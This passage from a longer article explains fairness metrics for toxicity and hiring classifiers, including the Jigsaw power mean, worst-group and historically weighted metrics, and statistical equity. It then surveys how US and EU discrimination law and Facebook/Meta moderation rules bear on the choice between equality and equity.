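The framework is still useful for showing what a comparison of error rates leaves out. Suppose 1,000 comments mention group B, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are toxic. Raising the threshold cuts B's rate of wrongful flags from 15% to 5%, which spares 90 harmless comments from removal, but it also raises the share of toxic comments missed from 10% to 40%, which leaves 30 more of them on the website. If a missed toxic comment does more than three times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the change leaves B worse off overall, even though the highest rate of wrongful flags among the groups has fallen.

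### The power mean in the Jigsaw competition

The best-known metric of this kind for text classifiers comes from a 2019 competition on bias in toxicity detection, which Jigsaw ran on Kaggle. According to Jigsaw's slides on the Data Council website, more than 3,000 teams took part and the data came from a set of two million comments.

MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of past competitions for testing AI agents, reproduces the scoring in code. It uses AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. For each of nine groups, the code computes three AUCs:

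- The first uses only comments that mention the group, and is low if the classifier cannot separate the toxic ones from the harmless ones.
- The second compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not, and is low if the classifier raises false alarms about the group.
- The third compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not, and is low if the classifier misses attacks on the group.

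Separating false alarms from missed attacks prevents the two errors from cancelling out, as they can in a signed mean. The code then combines the nine groups' results on each AUC with a power mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here v_i is the AUC for group i, n is the number of groups, and p is −5. The final score is the average of the three power means and the AUC for all comments. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023), a study of how researchers combine results across groups, also gives −5 as the competition's exponent. The code of Intel's *bias auc*, a tool for calculating the same metrics, gives the same value.

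A negative exponent in a power mean makes low values count for more. If two groups have AUCs of 0.9 and 0.6, raising them to the power −5 gives about 1.69 and 12.86. The average of these is 7.28, and raising that to the power −1/5 gives a power mean of 0.67, compared with a plain average of 0.75. Improving the lower AUC from 0.6 to 0.7 would lift the power mean to 0.76, while improving the higher one from 0.9 to 1.0 would lift it only to 0.68. Levelling down, by reducing 0.9 to 0.6, would lower it to 0.6.

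The exponent of the power mean determines how much priority the worst-off group gets. When the exponent is 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, and as the exponent falls, the power mean approaches the lowest value.

| Exponent | Two groups (0.9 and 0.6) | Nine groups (eight at 0.9, one at 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| −1 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| −5 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| −∞ (the minimum) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

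The last column shows a weakness of the competition's metric. With nine groups, eight good results partly hide the bad one even at −5.

The right sign for the exponent also depends on whether higher or lower values are better. A negative exponent emphasises the worst-off group for AUCs, where higher is better, but the better-off group for error rates. With error rates of 5% and 15%, an exponent of −5 gives 5.7%, close to the better-off group's rate, while +5 gives 13.1%.

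MLE-bench's version is unusual in that it rounds every prediction to toxic or harmless before computing the AUCs, which discards the rest of the ranking. A toxic comment scored 0.51 therefore counts the same as one scored 0.99.

### Combining many groups without rewarding levelling down

Han and colleagues distinguish three quantities that a researcher can combine across groups: each group's own result, its difference from the average, and its ratio to the average. They recommend using each group's own result if the main concern is how well each group does, and differences or ratios if the concern is inequality between groups.

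This choice determines whether a metric can reward levelling down, whatever the exponent. A power mean of differences with a large positive exponent gives the most weight to the group furthest from the average, but it is still zero if the developer makes every group's result equally bad, because all the differences are then zero.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) extends common fairness metrics to more than two groups and more than two labels. It uses the largest absolute difference between any two groups, and justifies this with Rawls's principle of judging a system by how it treats the most disadvantaged group. The formula does not match that justification, because it gives a perfect result when all groups are treated equally badly. A metric based on Rawls's principle would report the worst-off group's own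 rate.

Their metrics do detect unfairness to a combination of race and gender, which separate checks on each can miss. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about Black women and about white men, and none about Black men or white women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 5% for each race and each gender. Grazioso and colleagues treat every combination as its own group, so the 10-point differences become visible.

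### Weighting the gaps in a paired test

The competition's metric needs comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. A test with counterfactual pairs often has no labels, only score gaps. A tester can still give one direction priority by multiplying gaps against the minoritised group by a weight w:

$$\text{weighted mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(w\max(g_i, 0) + \max(-g_i, 0)\bigr)$$

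Here g_i is the gap in pair i, and a positive gap disadvantages the minoritised group. When w is 1, the metric is the mean of the absolute gaps. Suppose w is 2 and the test has five pairs, with a gap of zero in every pair not mentioned. A model with two gaps of +1 gets 0.8, while a model with two gaps of −1 gets 0.4. A model with one gap of +2 and one of −2 gets 1.2, because gaps in opposite directions do not cancel.

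This expresses the milder form of equity, but it does not prevent levelling down. The placeholder model's equally high scores would get a perfect result whatever the weight. To prevent that as well, the tester must know the right answer for at least one sentence in each pair and check the scores against it.

### Building past disadvantage into the target

A weight makes some gaps count for more but leaves the target at zero. Mehrabi, Huang and Morstatter (2020), in *Statistical Equity*, move the target itself. They require the sum of past and predicted rates to be equal for two groups, a and b:

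$$p(\hat{Y} \mid A=a) + p(Y \mid A=a) = p(\hat{Y} \mid A=b) + p(Y \mid A=b)$$

Y is the outcome in the historical data, Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, and A is the group. Suppose a bank approved 60% of men's applications in the past and 40% of women's. Ordinary parity would require the classifier to approve both at the same rate. Statistical equity would require a gap of the same size as the historical one but in the opposite direction, so the classifier would have to approve women at a rate 20 percentage points higher than men. If it approved 60% of women's applications and 40% of men's, each group's past and predicted approval rates would add up to 100%.

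This is the stronger form of equity. To train a classifier this way, Mehrabi and colleagues add a penalty to the usual one for inaccurate predictions:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \beta F_{\text{equity}}(\theta) + (1-\beta)L(\theta)$$

L measures inaccuracy, and θ stands for the model's settings. F_equity is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation above, summed over all outcomes. A larger β gives equity more influence over the result.

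They compared this with ordinary training and with a version that aims for parity, using gender as the protected attribute. One dataset recorded whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. The table shows averages over ten random splits of the data, with β set to 0.5. The gap is the difference between women and men when past outcomes and predictions are pooled.

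| Training | Accuracy, income | Reduction in pooled gap, income | Accuracy, reoffending | Reduction in pooled gap, reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.76% | – | 66.80% | – |
| Parity | 84.36% | 1.30 points | 66.41% | 2.26 points |
| Equity | 82.00% | 2.61 points | 65.17% | 4.81 points |

Equity training reduced the pooled gap about twice as much as parity training, but lowered accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on the income data and 1.63 on the reoffending data. The second loss was not statistically significant. Equity training was likely to do better on this measure because it targets the gap in pooled past and predicted outcomes.

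Mehrabi and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop by repeatedly labelling a portion of the test data with the model's own predictions, adding it to the training data, and retraining the model. The gap in the growing dataset shrank more with equity training than with the other two. This shows that equity training can offset a historical gap in a dataset, but not that anyone's real circumstances improved, because the new labels were only predictions.

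The formula also treats every historical difference as an injustice to correct, which is risky. For example, recorded reoffending is usually higher among men. If that is true of the reoffending dataset, full statistical equity would require the classifier to predict reoffending more often for women, to make up for their lower past rate. The method makes sense only when the outcome is a benefit that one group wrongly missed, such as a loan, so it does not suit sentiment or toxicity scores.

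To find out what the public thinks of equity, the researchers asked 150 online workers to choose between it and parity in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Prefer equity | Prefer parity |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures illustrating the ideals | 134 | 16 |
| School loans, considering past scholarships | 115 | 35 |
| Subsidised housing, considering past distribution by race | 59 | 91 |
| College places, favouring first-generation students | 44 | 106 |

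Nearly everyone preferred equity in the abstract, but most chose parity for housing and college places. The loan scenario concerned each student's own history, whereas the housing scenario concerned the history of a race, which may explain part of the difference. The college result fits this explanation less well, because being the first in a family to attend is a fact about the individual student. With only one question on each topic, it is hard to tell why people chose as they did, but a general preference for equity does not determine how they would judge a particular use of it.

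### The group that is worst off now and the group that was worst off before

A worst-group metric gives priority to whichever group the classifier currently treats worst. Historical weights can favour a different group, because they are based on past disadvantage outside the classifier and apply even if this classifier treats the group well.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two toxicity classifiers, and B is again the minoritised group.

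| Classifier | A's wrongful flags | B's wrongful flags | Worst rate | A's rate plus twice B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12% | 6% | 12 | 24 |
| Y | 7% | 9% | 9 | 25 |

If we compare the classifiers by their worst group rate, Y is better because no group's rate is above 9%. If we count B's rate twice, X is better, although it flags comments about A twice as often as comments about B.

The same choice arises with language models that select job candidates. Most of the models in recent tests favoured women and Black applicants, so a worst-group metric would usually give priority to men and white applicants. A historical weight would still favour women and Black applicants. The nine groups in the Jigsaw competition include men, Christians and white people as well as women, Muslims and Black people. The power mean would have given priority to whichever group had the lowest AUC.

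Worst-group metrics therefore suit someone who believes in equality but rejects levelling down. They treat a high error rate as equally serious whichever group suffers it, and differ from a symmetric metric only in that the goal is not a gap of zero. Someone who believes in equity has reason to want weights tied to particular groups. The choice between worst-group metrics and group-specific weights often makes no practical difference, because the group with a history of disadvantage is also the one the classifier treats worst, as in most tests of racial bias in sentiment analysis.

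### Who sets the weights

To set a historical weight, someone must decide which groups have suffered disadvantage and how much more an error against them should count. Statistical equity takes the historical gap from the data instead, but the developer still chooses which data count as history. The formula also gives past and predicted rates equal weight, whether the historical data cover one year or fifty.

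Worst-group metrics involve fewer choices, but someone still has to choose which groups to compare, and a group left out cannot be identified as the worst off. The power mean also requires an exponent, and −5 is no more natural than −3 or −10.

Developers can reduce disagreement over the weight by publishing the value at which their decision would change. Classifier X has a weighted sum of 12 + 6w and Y has 7 + 9w, so the two tie when w is 5/3. Anyone who thinks an error against B is more than about 1.7 times as serious should prefer X, and everyone else should prefer Y. People who disagree about whether the weight should be 2 or 4 would both choose X, so they don't need to settle the weight for this decision.

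A weighted metric does not always favour the disadvantaged. Han and colleagues mention earlier work that gives larger groups more weight. This makes sense for estimating how many people a fault affects, but it works against small minorities.

### Chance results in small groups

A metric that depends on the worst group is sensitive to chance, because small groups have the least reliable error rates. In the training data for TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators Example Colab*, a tutorial on checking a toxicity classifier, only about 6,600 of 1.08 million comments concern homosexuality, and even fewer concern bisexuality. About 8% of all the comments are toxic. At that rate, roughly 530 of the comments about homosexuality would be toxic, and a test set a tenth of the size would contain 53. If the classifier's true miss rate were 20%, the rate measured on those 53 comments could easily be anywhere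 from about 10% to 30%.

Sampling error is a more serious problem when a metric picks the worst of many groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments about each of ten groups, and is tested on 100 harmless comments per group. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 8.6% on average, even though the true rates are equal. A developer might work for months to fix a difference that does not exist. With 10,000 comments per group, the highest rate would average about 5.3%.

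Combining attributes produces very small groups. Nine age categories, three genders and five races make 135 combinations. Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge that many such groups contain too few people for reliable rates, and note that some researchers therefore weight each group's disparity by the group's size. This reduces the noise but also removes much of the priority for small groups. Evaluators can keep that priority, and still be open about the uncertainty, by publishing a margin of error for each group and collecting more examples for the groups with the widest margins.

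### Losses to other groups

Methods that aim to help a worse-off group may harm another, and the usual summary figures can hide it. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common method that makes some training examples count more than others, so that group and outcome are no longer linked. The weight for each combination of group S and outcome C is:

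$$w = \frac{P(S)\,P(C)}{P(S \text{ and } C)}$$

The simulations used 3,000 datasets for each of several conditions. In one condition, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of the minority had an illness, compared with 10% of the majority. The overall rate is 10.7%, so each true case in the minority gets a weight of 10.7 divided by 13.5, or about 0.79, and counts for less in training.

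The gap in missed cases between the two groups shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three quarters of that reduction came from the model missing more of the minority's cases. The share it missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. When the group with the higher rate was instead the majority, its share of missed cases rose by only 2 points, because the method pulls both groups towards the overall rate, which is already close to the majority's.

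Toxicity classifiers could have a similar problem, since comments that mention marginalised groups are often more likely to be attacks. If the labels are accurate, reweighting could make a classifier miss more attacks on the groups that are attacked most. But if annotators were too quick to label mentions of these groups as hateful, reweighting could correct for that bias. Ionescu and colleagues make this point about medical records, which may undercount illness in groups that doctors screen less often. Their simulations used accurate labels, so they don't test the case of biased labels.

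One way to rule out such losses is to require that no group does worse than before. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested 13 methods against this standard on up to seven image datasets, comparing them with a carefully tuned model that used no fairness method. They chose each method's settings to meet the standard where possible, which should have made the standard easier to meet.

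Even so, in 39 of the 90 combinations of method and dataset, both groups did worse on the test images than with the ordinary model. Both did better in 29. In nine the worse-off group gained while the other lost, and in 13 the reverse happened. Many of the differences were small, and text classifiers may behave differently. Still, aiming at the right quantity was evidently not enough to ensure better results. A method that penalises the gap between groups harmed both groups on five of the seven datasets, and so did GroupDRO, which trains a model to do as well as possible for its worst group. The most successful method improved results for both groups on all seven datasets. It was a general technique for training on randomly altered copies of the images, and was not designed to reduce bias.

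The no-harm standard would reject levelling down, but also some changes that most people would welcome. If the classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments about A and 15% of those about B could move to 6% and 7%, the worst rate would fall from 15% to 7%, and the sum that counts B twice would fall from 35 to 20. The standard would still forbid the change, because it rules out any loss to the better-off group, however small. Historical weights can instead allow too large a loss to that group. If B's rate counted three times, a change that raised A's rate by five points and lowered B's by only two would count as progress. Mittelstadt and colleagues take a middle position, accepting a loss to one group only if it is necessary to help another. By that rule, the developer could accept 6% and 7%, provided that no available change would help B as much without the extra point for A.

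## What discrimination law and platform rules require

The law or a platform's rules sometimes determine whether a developer must choose equality or equity. Software that screens job applicants has to comply with employment law, and a classifier that moderates posts has to apply the website's definition of hate speech. In either case, a fairness metric is suitable only if classifiers score better on it by doing what the rules require.

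### Two readings of discrimination law

Legal scholars disagree about what discrimination law is for. Balkin and Siegel (2003) discuss two readings in *The American Civil Rights Tradition*. On the anticlassification reading, the law forbids treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait, while on the antisubordination reading, it forbids keeping some groups in a lower social position. Racially segregated schools violated the law on both readings, since they sorted children by race and marked Black children as inferior. The readings conflict over affirmative action, which sorts people by race in order to weaken a hierarchy.

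Anticlassification corresponds to equality. Under it, a gap against white applicants is as much a violation as one against Black applicants, so a symmetric metric on counterfactual pairs is suitable. A signed mean alone would be a poor choice, because the law protects individuals and opposite gaps cancel in the average. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) links anticlassification to "fairness through unawareness", which means withholding the protected trait from the model. Paired tests are stricter, because they can detect when a model with no field for gender still scores applicants differently based on their first names.

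Antisubordination corresponds to equity and suits a metric that gives more weight to gaps against a historically disadvantaged group. A worst-group metric suits it less well, because the group a classifier treats worst may be white men.

American courts have moved towards anticlassification. Roosevelt and Stottlemyer (2016) explain in *The Fight for Equal Protection* that the Supreme Court applies its most demanding test, strict scrutiny, whenever a government classifies people by race, even to help a minority. Classifications by sex face a somewhat easier test. Wang points out that the legality of using a protected trait in an algorithm may therefore depend on the trait. These constitutional tests apply to governments, whereas private employers mainly have to worry about Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

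The antisubordination reading persists. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites several scholars who think that courts still consider how a ruling affects social hierarchy, even when they formally apply anticlassification. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for antisubordination in data-driven decisions, but concedes that legislatures would have to commit to it and that courts increasingly scrutinise such remedies.

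### Ames and claims by majority-group employees

In 2025 the Supreme Court decided whether an employee from a majority group needs more evidence of discrimination than one from a minority group. Marlean Ames, a straight woman, had worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services for 15 years. As Howe recounts in *Supreme Court rules for straight woman* (2025), the department turned her down for a new position and gave it to a lesbian. It also demoted Ames to a job that paid little more than half as much and replaced her with a gay man. Ames sued for discrimination based on sexual orientation.

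A federal appeals court rejected the claim because Ames had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the department was an unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. Evidence that a gay manager had made the decisions might have been enough, but the managers were straight. Minority employees did not have to meet this extra requirement.

On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the lower court's decision and sent the case back, according to the docket for *Marlean A. Ames, Petitioner v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2024). Justice Jackson's opinion relied on the wording of Title VII, which protects every "individual" without distinguishing majorities from minorities. CBS News reported that the ruling makes discrimination claims by members of majority groups easier in 20 states and the District of Columbia, where courts had applied a stricter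 standard to them.

The ruling matters for anyone who wants to weight score gaps differently by group, although the case did not involve software and the court did not decide whether Ohio had discriminated against Ames. Most language models in recent hiring tests favoured women and Black applicants. A white man whom such a model rejects now faces the same initial burden of proof everywhere as a Black woman would. An employer who tolerated the gap because it favoured women and Black applicants would be relying on a distinction that Title VII does not make.

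### What the four-fifths rule compares

Ames alleged disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. American law also recognises disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. The best-known check for it is the four-fifths rule in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978.

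Under the rule, an employer calculates the share of applicants selected from each race, sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies have generally regarded a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Because the result is a ratio, a gap of two percentage points passes when the selection rates are 50% and 48% but fails when they are 5% and 3%.

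The 0.8 threshold is flexible. Under the guidelines, a smaller disparity can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if there were few applicants. An employer can defend a disparity by showing that the selection method is job-related and necessary for the business, but may still lose if a less discriminatory method would work as well.

The four-fifths rule and a paired test can easily give different results. Suppose screening software marks down applicants who have taken breaks from work, and passes 45% of men and 30% of women. Changing the name on a résumé does not change its score, so every counterfactual pair has a gap of zero, but the ratio of pass rates is 0.67, below the rule's 0.8 threshold. Other software might subtract points for a woman's name and still satisfy the four-fifths rule because the women who applied happened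 to have stronger résumés. A paired test would detect the penalty, and an overall ratio above 0.8 does not make it legal to deliberately mark down women's names.

The rule treats all groups the same way. It does not name any historically disadvantaged group, and if women have the highest selection rate, it compares men's rate with theirs. Someone who wants the law to break down hierarchies may value disparate impact claims, but the usual measure for them gives no weight to past disadvantage.

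### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as they legally could. Several have since acted on this:

- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has an enforcement plan that gives priority to disparate treatment and shifts attention away from disparate impact, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*.
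- The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports its reasons, which are that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies take decisions based on race.
- The Justice Department has concluded that disparate impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional, as DLA Piper's *US federal* reports. The law firm nevertheless advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact.

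The EEOC may soon withdraw its official support for the four-fifths rule. National Law Review reports that the commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. According to the commission's summary, this would not affect how other agencies apply them. The proposal later went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

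None of this repeals the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can bring claims without the government's help. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed such a claim to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants. State laws also apply. But the Supreme Court could hold the federal claim unconstitutional, a possibility Justice Scalia raised in 2009. He argued that a law that makes employers worry about unequal results also encourages them to take race into account.

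### A screening classifier under American law

For a classifier that screens applicants, American law therefore comes closest to requiring a symmetric paired test. If the software rejects a résumé under one name and accepts it under another, whether the applicant has a complaint does not depend on which name it favored. Comparing selection rates is a sensible second check, since private and state claims remain possible.

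It is less clear when a biased classifier counts as disparate treatment, which usually requires intent. Xiang and Raji argue that software cannot have intentions, so it is debatable whether the concept applies to an algorithm. But the people who choose the software do have intentions, so an employer who knew about a gap and kept the software because of it would probably be in a weaker position than one who had never noticed the gap.

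The law also limits how an employer can close a gap between groups. Since 1991, Title VII has banned adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This appears to rule out setting a lower threshold for one group, at least if a model's rating of a résumé counts as an employment-related test.

Retraining the model or choosing a different one is harder to judge. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) describes the turn towards anticlassification in such cases as a basic challenge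 to fairness methods, most of which use protected traits.

Xiang and Raji explain that other scholars read *Ricci* more narrowly, emphasising that many of the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam, which people assessed by an algorithm have seldom done. This reading is more convincing when a developer compares several models before any of them has screened a real applicant than when an employer sees a shortlist, dislikes its racial mix and runs a different model. In the first case, nobody has yet earned a result to lose.

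Openly favouring a disadvantaged group has also become riskier. The EEOC's 1979 guidelines described when employers could voluntarily consider race or sex to address past discrimination or imbalances. The commission rescinded the guidelines in summer 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defence. In a statement quoted by HR Dive (2026), the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, said the change confirms that Title VII protects all American workers equally. The rescission does not overturn the Supreme Court decisions of 1979 and 1987 that allowed some voluntary plans, but a company that built a historical weight into its hiring software would take a considerable legal risk.

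### Positive action in the European Union

European Union law also protects members of majority groups, but it leaves more room for equity. Its treaties and equality directives allow, but mostly do not require, member states to maintain or adopt "positive action", measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected trait.

Three decisions of the EU's Court of Justice on sex mark out the limits:

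- In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically gave priority to women over equally qualified men wherever women were underrepresented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference in North Rhine-Westphalia, because an employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. Every candidate had to receive an objective assessment.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured a less qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex as long as the difference in merit was not too great.

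Software that added points to every woman's application would closely resemble the Swedish rule, since some women would overtake better-qualified men. Software would be closer to *Marschall* if it ranked candidates without regard to sex and flagged ties for a human recruiter, who could then prefer the woman but also consider the man's circumstances. The basic score should therefore still pass a symmetric paired test, and any preference should come after scoring.

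The court's main decisions concern women, so it is less certain how far employers may take positive action for race or religion. It is also unclear whether a weight that a developer uses only to choose between two models counts as positive action, because it doesn't promote any identifiable candidate. For unintended disadvantages, EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Courts ask whether a neutral practice puts a group at a "particular disadvantage" and whether the practice is objectively justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down fails the substantive aims of equality law.

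### Facebook's group-neutral rules

Facebook's hate speech rules show the effects equality can have when a website applies it to millions of posts. Angwin and Grassegger (2017) obtained internal training documents for ProPublica's *Facebook's Secret Censorship Rules Protect White Men From Hate Speech But Not Black Children*. Moderators had to remove attacks on groups defined by protected traits, such as race, sex and religion, and the rules treated every race, sex and religion the same. A group lost its protection if its description also included an unprotected trait, such as age or occupation. The rules therefore protected "white men", a group defined by race and sex, but not "Black children" or "female drivers".

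Under these rules, Facebook removed a Black activist's post that called all white people racist, but left up a congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims because the call targeted only a subset of Muslims. Monika Bickert, the company's head of global policy management, said that rules for a global community do not always lead to perfect outcomes because people around the world disagree about what is acceptable.

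The Washington Post reported from internal documents that in 2020 Facebook made its automated systems less likely to delete contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, as part of a project to concentrate on the "worst of the worst" (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). Such comments still broke the rules, and users could still report them, but Facebook deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day. A spokeswoman said that hate speech against underrepresented groups can be the most harmful, and that the company was focusing its technology on what users and experts considered most serious.

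A later Washington Post article by Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg (2021) described research done before the change, which found that roughly 90% of the posts subject to removal as hate speech expressed contempt, inferiority or disgust about white people and men. The researchers had proposed automatically removing only the attacks that users rated as most harmful, which were largely aimed at minorities. Executives resisted, the article said, because they feared a system that protected some groups more than others, and they adopted the narrower change instead.

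The 90% figure does not prove that the classifier was biased against people who criticise men. If users post 9,000 mild insults about men and 1,000 vicious attacks on Muslims in a day, and the classifier catches 80% of each, it removes 7,200 insults and 800 attacks. Men are then the subject of 90% of the removals, even though the miss rate is the same for both groups. The 200 remaining attacks may do more harm than the 1,800 remaining insults, but a metric that compares miss rates does not account for this difference in severity.

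These numbers are invented, and the real classifier probably did not catch the same share of each kind of attack. "Men are trash" is easy for software to recognise, while attacks on minorities are often coded or depend on an image. Whatever the real shares were, the 2020 change was a form of equity in enforcement, because the software prioritised some prohibited attacks over others while the written rules stayed neutral.

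### Meta's policy from January 2025

Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed its moderation policy again in January 2025. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would drop restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender identity, arguing that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and the company would generally wait for a user to report less severe ones. Kaplan also cited errors, estimating that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

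Meta's revised rules generally prohibit calling people mentally ill because of a protected trait, but explicitly allow it when the trait is gender or sexual orientation. Meta's stated reason is political and religious debate about transgender and gay people. Under these rules, a moderation classifier should flag "Christians are mentally ill" but not "Gay people are mentally ill". The policy makes this pair an asymmetric counterfactual, so a symmetric metric would penalise a classifier for following the policy.

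Someone who considers the exception harmful could reasonably want the metric to expose it. A tester therefore has to decide whether to test compliance with Meta's rules or whether the rules protect people. A compliance test should use the labels the policy requires, and a test of protection should use the judgments of the people the posts attack.

### Harm that a lawful metric can miss

A classifier can also comply with discrimination law and still do harm. Much of American discrimination law covers only particular areas, such as employment, housing and credit. Xiang and Raji cite Facebook's advertising tools, which once let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity". After lawsuits and government charges, the company restricted this for advertisements in those three areas, but not in others. A company that analyses the sentiment of customer reviews may likewise face no legal limit on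 how much its scores differ between groups.

Legal categories can hide harm too. Xiang and Raji note that Black women have often struggled to win cases when they could not show discrimination against Black people in general or women in general.

A developer is free to measure more than the law requires. Calculating a metric does not change anybody's score, so the developer can use a signed or weighted metric to decide which fault to investigate first, then repair the cause while treating every applicant alike. If a model gives lower scores to résumés that mention a women's chess club, the developer can remove the word "women's" as an influence on the score without adding points for women.

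New York City already separates measurement from treatment in this way. Since 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish the results of an independent bias audit. For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median and divides it by the highest group's share. The audit rule sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to adjust anyone's score. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly allowed developers of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, to process sensitive personal data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

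US federal policy is making this kind of diagnosis harder. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end employers' reports on the demographic make-up of their workforces. Companies could still collect the data, but they would have less reason to, and outsiders would have less data to compare. Measurement also carries a legal risk, because a rejected applicant may be able to use an employer's internal figures as evidence that the employer knew about a gap and did nothing.
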